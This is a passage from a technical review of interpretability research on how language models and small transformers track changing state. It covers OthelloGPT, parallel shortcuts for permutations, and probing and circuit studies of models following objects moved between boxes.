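According to the paper's abstract, the effect is about five to ten times stronger for the chosen pattern, but this is true only for some of the measures and squares. The average fall in probability was less than twice as large. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise the move.

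The rules may be only part of how the network computes the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) found that attention heads copy the colours of discs from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism predicted the colours after the attention step with 81.8% accuracy. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the trapped ones.

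Maar expected individual neurons to handle the flips, but keeping only the neurons that matched the relevant rules worked no better than removing every neuron in the layer, except in later layers where many neurons remained. This is mild evidence that single neurons don't follow clear rules, although Maar tested only one set of rules and couldn't exclude a programming error.

### Are local rules the opposite of a world model?

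On one reading, special-case rules are pattern matching because, as Mitchell objects, they are neither abstract nor easy to adapt. Relying on such rules would explain the network's rare illegal moves, and a network with millions of parameters has room for thousands of them.

On another reading, the network uses the rules to build its world model. The rules add their results to a shared record of the board, and experiments that edit this record show that later layers use it. Singh and colleagues found evidence that there is only one such record, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. The original probe of the sixth layer was 99.4% accurate. After they removed the directions it used, a newly trained probe was only 33% accurate, no better than chance.

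A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post points out that a computer circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also looks like a mass of unrelated local checks, yet it carries out an algorithm. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the checks. The rules of Othello generate the legal-move patterns, but no one has shown that a short description could generate the checks made by the neurons that compute the board.

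Even without such a description, the second reading fits the evidence from the edits better.

### Does a parallel shortcut count as tracking?

Liu, Ash and colleagues define a shortcut as a method whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. If pressing "up" on the top floor does nothing, subtracting downs from ups no longer gives the lift's position. In the four-floor building, five ups followed by one down leave the lift on floor 2, but subtraction gives 4. A network can still take a shortcut by finding the last time the lift was at the top or bottom and counting from there. The researchers proved that two layers are enough for any number of floors and moves, with a small addition to the usual transformer design. They also found attention heads in a trained network that detected when the lift was last at the top or bottom.

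A method like this should count as state tracking if it always gives the right state, because the definition doesn't require going through every intermediate state. Similarly, a person can total a column of numbers by adding them in pairs, without working out each running total.

A shortcut that is valid in principle may not always work in a trained network, because the network may have learned it only for familiar cases. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to say whether a list contained an odd or even number of 1s. The transformers did well on lists with about as many 1s as 0s, but their accuracy fell when the proportion changed. They were probably counting the 1s, which is a valid method, but had learned which totals were even only for totals that were common in training.

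Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly found that their transformers learned largely separate solutions for lists of different lengths, so training on one length helped little with another and sometimes did harm. Recurrent networks could reuse the same update at every step. Parallel methods can also work on longer lists. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a transformer-based network with a built-in, tree-like combination step. With five objects, its error rate stayed very low on lists much longer than those in training.

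A model may also work out the correct state too late to use it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Fred, who takes his fishing pole to the bank. A model may work out only in a middle layer that this is a river bank. When it reads a later question about a cash machine, its early layers can't use that result, so it may answer as if Fred had gone to a financial institution.

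Whether a shortcut counts as tracking therefore depends on how widely it works and whether the rest of the network can use the result. Researchers can test how widely it works by using longer lists of changes and unusual proportions of each change. They can use activation patching to test whether the rest of the network can use the result.

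## Tracing how language models follow objects between boxes

To test how well ordinary language models follow a series of changes, researchers often use stories about objects in boxes. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023), Kim and Schuster introduced the standard version. The text gives the contents of seven boxes and describes up to 12 changes. It then breaks off at a phrase such as "Box 1 contains", which the model has to complete. Here is a shorter example with three boxes:

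| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting contents) | hat | book, jar | apple |
| Move the hat from Box 0 to Box 2. | empty | book, jar | apple, hat |
| Remove the jar from Box 1. | empty | book | apple, hat |
| Put the bell into Box 1. | empty | book, bell | apple, hat |

If the question is about Box 1, the answer is the book and the bell. The model can name them in either order, but it must name both and nothing else.

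### Limiting help from wording

The wording of an instruction can reveal the answer, as it did in the early probing study of BART and T5. Most of the beakers in its test still had their starting contents, and Kim and Schuster analyzed the rest. Of all the beakers, 24.9% had held liquid and were now empty, and an instruction to drain a beaker reveals that it is empty whatever it held before. Another 12.4% had changed in other ways, and the probe was right only 3.1% of the time on these. So nearly all the changed beakers that it got right were empty.

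The boxes task has several precautions against this:

- A program chooses the objects and changes at random, so it doesn't help to know that eggs often end up in bowls.
- No instruction empties a box, so no single sentence settles the answer.
- In one version, the worked examples in the prompt share almost no words with the test, apart from "the" and "into".
- No pattern of starting contents, such as two objects in the first box and one in each of the others, appears in both training and test data.

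The researchers also compare models with a program that randomly chooses up to three of the objects mentioned in the same clause as the box. For Box 1 in the example, it would choose from the book, the jar and the bell. A model that only associates these words with Box 1 should do no better than this program.

A model could still solve the basic version by checking only the last mention of each object, without knowing what was in any box along the way. This works because every change names the objects it affects, so the last sentence that mentions an object always shows where it is now or that it has been removed. Kim and Schuster therefore wrote a harder version with instructions to move the contents of one box to another without naming the objects.

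The models they tested are now very old. GPT-3 mostly repeated the starting contents, while one GPT-3.5 model was still right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to the same box. Changing the wording of the worked examples reduced its accuracy only slightly. When some instructions named no objects, it beat the random program after a few changes but not after many. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on much more code than GPT-3, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) found that extra training on code helped open models too.

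Small changes of wording can matter more in conversation. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues took dialogues about things like who left oranges in the garage and made changes such as swapping two objects or adding a "not". Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly, but it got the original and every altered version right for only 49% of conversations. Part of the problem was that the model favored "no", answering correctly 95% of the time when the answer was no and 55% when it was yes.

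### Small models and human readers

The boxes task is closer to a logic puzzle than to ordinary reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories instead. In a typical story, a woman tidying her room puts a postcard in a box and notices a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of the objects ends up.

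The study tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. In one task they wrote the location, and in the other they chose between two continuations. For the second task, the researchers checked which continuation had the higher probability under a language model.

People chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89.0% for one object in one place to 76.0% for three objects moving between three places. Pythia models reached human level at 410 million parameters. Their accuracy rose from 53.5%, barely above chance, with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no mistakes.

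To rule out word associations, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard" or with improbable ones such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned the stories with invented words a probability at least 10¹⁷ times lower, but their accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. The models therefore can't have been relying on which objects people usually keep in drawers.

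This control doesn't rule out the shortcut of finding an object's last mention. In all the published examples, the object's final location is the destination in the last sentence about moving it. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found signs of this shortcut in GPT-2 XL. When they asked where an object was, the attention heads that mattered most focused on the destination in the last sentence describing its move.

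The choice between continuations can be even easier. In the published example with one object and one place, the only place the story mentions is a bag. The correct continuation takes the photo from the bag to a drawer, and the wrong one takes it from the drawer to a box. A model that assigns higher probability to places already mentioned in the story would choose correctly.

The comparison with people also needs care, because a transformer can look back at every word of the story when it answers. Kim and Schuster suggest that a fair test would let people reread the text. The results show that small models can follow simple stories and that the boxes task underestimates them, but, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, not how the models do it.

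### Probes for one box and for all of them

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied how CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B keep track of objects by examining their activations as they completed texts about boxes and their contents. A model that updates a record of all seven boxes as it reads should have that record available by the end of the text. If it instead works out the answer only when it reaches the question, its activations at that point may contain only the contents of the box being asked about.

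The researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the last word before the answer, with one probe for each of 100 possible objects:

- Whole-world probes predict which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
- Queried-box probes predict whether the object is in the box that the question asks about.
- Mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned the object at all.

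They scored the first two only on objects that appear in the text. In CodeLlama-13B, the whole-world probes stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), and the queried-box probes reached about 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes were also accurate, so the activations contained a list of objects from the text, but the list wasn't organised by box. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

The 0.9 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always answered "not in this box" would score about 0.86. With seven boxes, only about one mentioned object in seven is in the box in question. More usefully, the paper's appendix reports that the queried-box probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there. Random guesses would be right about one time in seven, so the probes did find information about the box's contents,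 but far from a complete list.

The low score for the whole world is consistent with this. Someone who knew the contents of one box and guessed where the other objects were would place about 27% of the objects correctly (1/7 + 6/7 × 1/7).

A model might also update each box's contents in the sentence that changes them and retrieve the latest version later. The researchers tested this with probes at the box number in each of those sentences. The probes were 88% accurate, almost the same as probes at the question, but they found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. This comparison supports the conclusion better than the headline scores because it uses the same kind of probe at both positions.

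The model might instead apply the changes one by one, layer by layer, only after it reaches the question. In the example, Box 1 holds the book and jar, then the book, then the book and bell. If the model worked through these steps in order, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order and concluded that the models gather the relevant information in parallel.

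That result rules out a step-by-step calculation at the last word, but not the tree method that some transformers use for permutations, since a tree combines changes with each other and may never produce the earlier contents. A separate probe gives evidence against a tree, because the model didn't seem to combine changes as it read them. In a text that removes an apple and then a banana, the researchers could detect the banana's removal at the second sentence, but their probes for all the changes so far did little better than chance.

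### How the models find an object

The simplest case is an object that has been in the same box from the start. Earlier work had found a circuit for this, and Tang and colleagues found a similar one for objects that the text adds later. Their method, path patching, replaces the output of one attention head with its output from a text about different objects. If the right answer becomes much less likely, the head belongs to the circuit. The researchers then work backwards to find the heads that feed into it.

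Suppose the text puts the book in Box 1 and later asks what Box 1 contains. The circuit has four groups of heads, which work in this order:

1. At the first mention of Box 1, Group D reads the phrase and records the book's position in the list of objects.
2. At "Box 1" in the question, Group C looks back to the earlier mention and copies that position.
3. At the last word, Group B reads the position from the question.
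4. Group A uses it to look back at the book and raises the score of the word "book".

This is an example of binding, or keeping track of which object goes with which box. The groups pass along a position, such as "second object", and fetch the word only at the end. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a text with the objects in a different order. The model then named whichever object in the original text was at the copied position.

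The circuits explain only the first object in the answer. In texts that added one object, CodeLlama-13B started with a correct object 91% of the time but gave the complete answer only about 19% of the time. It usually named either the starting objects or the added one, but not both.

### When circuits overlap

To compare the circuits for starting and added objects, the researchers used the overlap coefficient. For two sets of heads X and Y, it is

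|X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

In CodeLlama-13B, Group D has 10 heads in the circuit for starting objects and 21 in the one for added objects. If three heads belonged to both, the coefficient would be 3/10, or 0.3. Dividing instead by the 28 heads that are in at least one of the two sets would give 3/28, or about 0.11. The coefficient is 1 whenever the larger set contains all of the smaller one, however many other heads it has.

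Groups A and B overlapped substantially, while Groups C and D shared few heads. The researchers also replaced one group at a time in one circuit with the matching group from the other. The circuits performed best when Group D was swapped, even though it had little overlap, so the overlap does not by itself show that the circuits start differently and finish in the same way.

Group D probably does the same job in both circuits, linking an object to a box, but on different kinds of sentence. One set of heads handles "The book is in Box 1" and the other handles "Put the bell into Box 1". If both sets record the link in the same form, the rest of the circuit can use either. Another experiment supports this indirectly. It found that the directions carrying an object's position at the last word were largely the same in both circuits, and that directions chosen for starting objects worked equally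 well for added ones.

Concluding from the successful exchange that the two groups do the same job requires a control that removes Group D without replacing it. If the circuit works almost as well without Group D, any replacement will seem to do Group D's job. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports that a similar circuit in Gemma-2-9B still chose the right object 89% of the time without its entire earliest group, probably because the information was already in the residual stream.

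### A tag that hides an object everywhere

Removals are harder to trace because the right answer depends on a word the model doesn't produce. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but raised those of removed objects much less, so the removed objects fell in the ranking. This also happened, to a lesser extent, when the sentence was about a different box. The researchers saw the same pattern in most of the other models they tested, including some without special training on code.

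The researchers suspected that the model tags removed objects. A probe could distinguish whether an object was in a box, had been removed from it or had never been there. It worked on the activations at the word for the object and on those at the box number.

To see which of these the model uses, they erased the information from the activations. For a probe that reads a single direction w of length 1, the edit is

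h′ = h − (w·h)w

Afterwards w·h′ = 0, so the probe has nothing to read. When the researchers erased the tag at the object's name in an early layer, the model named the removed object again and usually still named the others in the box. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, although the probe was more accurate there. This is another case where the model doesn't use the information that a probe reads best.

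A tag on the object's name marks the jar as gone but doesn't specify that it is gone from Box 1. This always works in the original task because no two boxes contain the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which it should fail, with 300 examples of each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how often erasing the tag in those cases made the model include it.

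| Text | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, 13B | Restored, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

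These failures are strong evidence for the tag, because the researchers predicted them from the model's activations and the original task would not have revealed them. But the first row is the weakest evidence of the three because it is ambiguous, unlike the second. Nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't hold one, so a sensible reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong and meant the hat in Box 3.

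Some of the missing objects may also be ordinary omissions, since CodeLlama-13B often leaves things out even when nothing is removed. Testing each text without the removal sentence would show how many. The edits help separate these omissions from failures caused by the removal, because they restored the pill in almost three-quarters of the failures. However, the researchers report only the best layer for each test, which makes the edits look somewhat more effective than they would with a layer chosen in advance.

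In the third row, Llama-3.1-70B almost always named the returned peach, which is hard to reconcile with a tag that hides an object everywhere. (Its 50% in the last column comes from only about three failures.) Moving an object raises the same problem. Tang and colleagues describe a move as a removal tag on the object plus a link to its new box, but a tag that hid the object everywhere would hide it in the new box too. The new link must be able to outweigh the tag, at least in the larger model. It is also unclear how the tag affects the answer, because attempts to trace its circuit failed.

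These experiments are also limited because they mostly used prompts without worked examples, where the models do poorly. When one change affected the box in question, Llama-3.1-70B gave the complete answer 29% of the time without examples and 91% with two. Removal still lowered the ranking of objects in other boxes when the prompt included examples, but some other effects disappeared in CodeLlama-13B. A model that performs well may therefore work somewhat differently from one that performs badly.

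### When the instructions name no objects

Tang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to keep a running record when every change names its objects, because the models can look up the relevant sentences once the question is asked. This would explain why the transformers trained on permutations combined the changes, while these models didn't.

Oh and Demberg tested instructions that don't name the objects to be moved. In their main example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The instruction is then to swap the items in Boxes S and R, and the question is what Box R contains. The answer is the sock, although it is never described as being in Box R.

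A model could update both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and look up Box S when asked about Box R. To distinguish these methods, the researchers copied activations between texts with different answers, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. Copying at the full stop affected only answers about the box in the original question. It should have changed answers about all three boxes if the model had already updated every box at that point. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect for all the boxes.

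The models therefore seem to work out the swap mainly when they have to answer, even when the instruction doesn't name the objects. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads determined which box the model looked up. Copying only this group's attention pattern from a text with a different arrangement raised the rabbit's score by 6.79 and a control object's score by 0.26.

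Oh and Demberg propose that each object has a position code and that the heads search for the matching one. Changing the code they search for had a large effect in Gemma-2-9B. The explanation is less certain for other models, since the same change had only a small effect in Gemma-3-12B and almost none in two Llama models, which seemed to rely more on the codes stored with the boxes and objects.

A single swap is also an easy case for a model that applies swaps only after the question arrives, because it needs just one substitution, from Box R to Box S. After ten swaps, the model would have to trace the object back through every swap that affected it, with each step depending on the one before. A transformer has a limited number of layers in which to do this, so combining the swaps as it reads them would be more useful. Oh and Demberg repeated part of their analysis with more boxes and one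 extra, irrelevant swap, but not with long chains.

### Records that the probes might miss

The whole-world probes test whether one vector records the location of each object by name. The circuits suggest that models often refer to objects by their order in the text instead. Suppose a model stores "the third object is in Box 1". To locate the jar, a probe would also need the information that the jar came third, and the order changes from text to text. Combining the two facts would be difficult with a linear probe, even if the model's record were perfect.

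*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) shows that models do use codes like this for facts that don't change. One text in the paper gives the birthplace and current home of several people. If Jose is the second person and his home is the second fact about him, the activations at the name of his home city contain the code (2, 2). In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear function could recover both numbers from these activations, and the codes formed a grid.

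The researchers then changed the activations for a city so that its code moved across the grid. The model was most likely to give that city as the answer when the code was in the right cell, and less likely as the code moved away from it. Changing the activations in random directions had little effect, so the models seem to use the grid.

None of these facts change during the text, so the grid isn't evidence of a running record. But it shows that a probe for named objects at the last word could miss such a record. A fairer test would label objects by their order in the text and also probe the activations at the words for the objects. Giving a probe the activations from the whole text at once would create a different problem, because a decoder like Liu's can do the tracking itself.

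The evidence from removal doesn't depend on these probes. If CodeLlama-13B kept a complete and accurate record of every box, however encoded, it would not lose track of a pill in Box 3 because someone took another from Box 0. It must therefore rely on something cruder, at least when objects leave a box.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Llama-3.1-70B made fewer of the predicted mistakes than CodeLlama-13B in all three tests, and it almost never missed the returned peach. The difference may not be due to size alone, because CodeLlama-13B also had extra training on code and comes from an older model family. Probes for the whole world state did poorly on the larger model too, so it may gather the answer more reliably when it reaches the question, without keeping a running record.

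No one appears to have published a similar analysis of a reasoning model on the boxes task. As in chess, such a model could keep its record of the boxes' contents in its written reasoning rather than in its activations. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it breaks a long history into shorter ones, so the signals at the box numbers have less time to fade.

Training can also encourage a model to keep a record internally. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained a language model to carry a state forward as it read, then tested it on tracking a value that flips between two settings and tracking several variables that affect each other. On sequences longer than those in training, the model did better than one that wrote out its reasoning. This shows that a language model can learn to update a state as it reads, but not that today's reasoning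 models do so without being trained to.

A simple experiment would be to put the question before the story. If the question asks for the contents of Box 1, the model needs to update only that box. If probes could then read the contents of Box 1 after every change, the missing record in the original experiments would probably be due more to the order of the text than to a limit on what the model can track. With a reasoning model, researchers could change one line of its written record and see whether the final answer changes to match.
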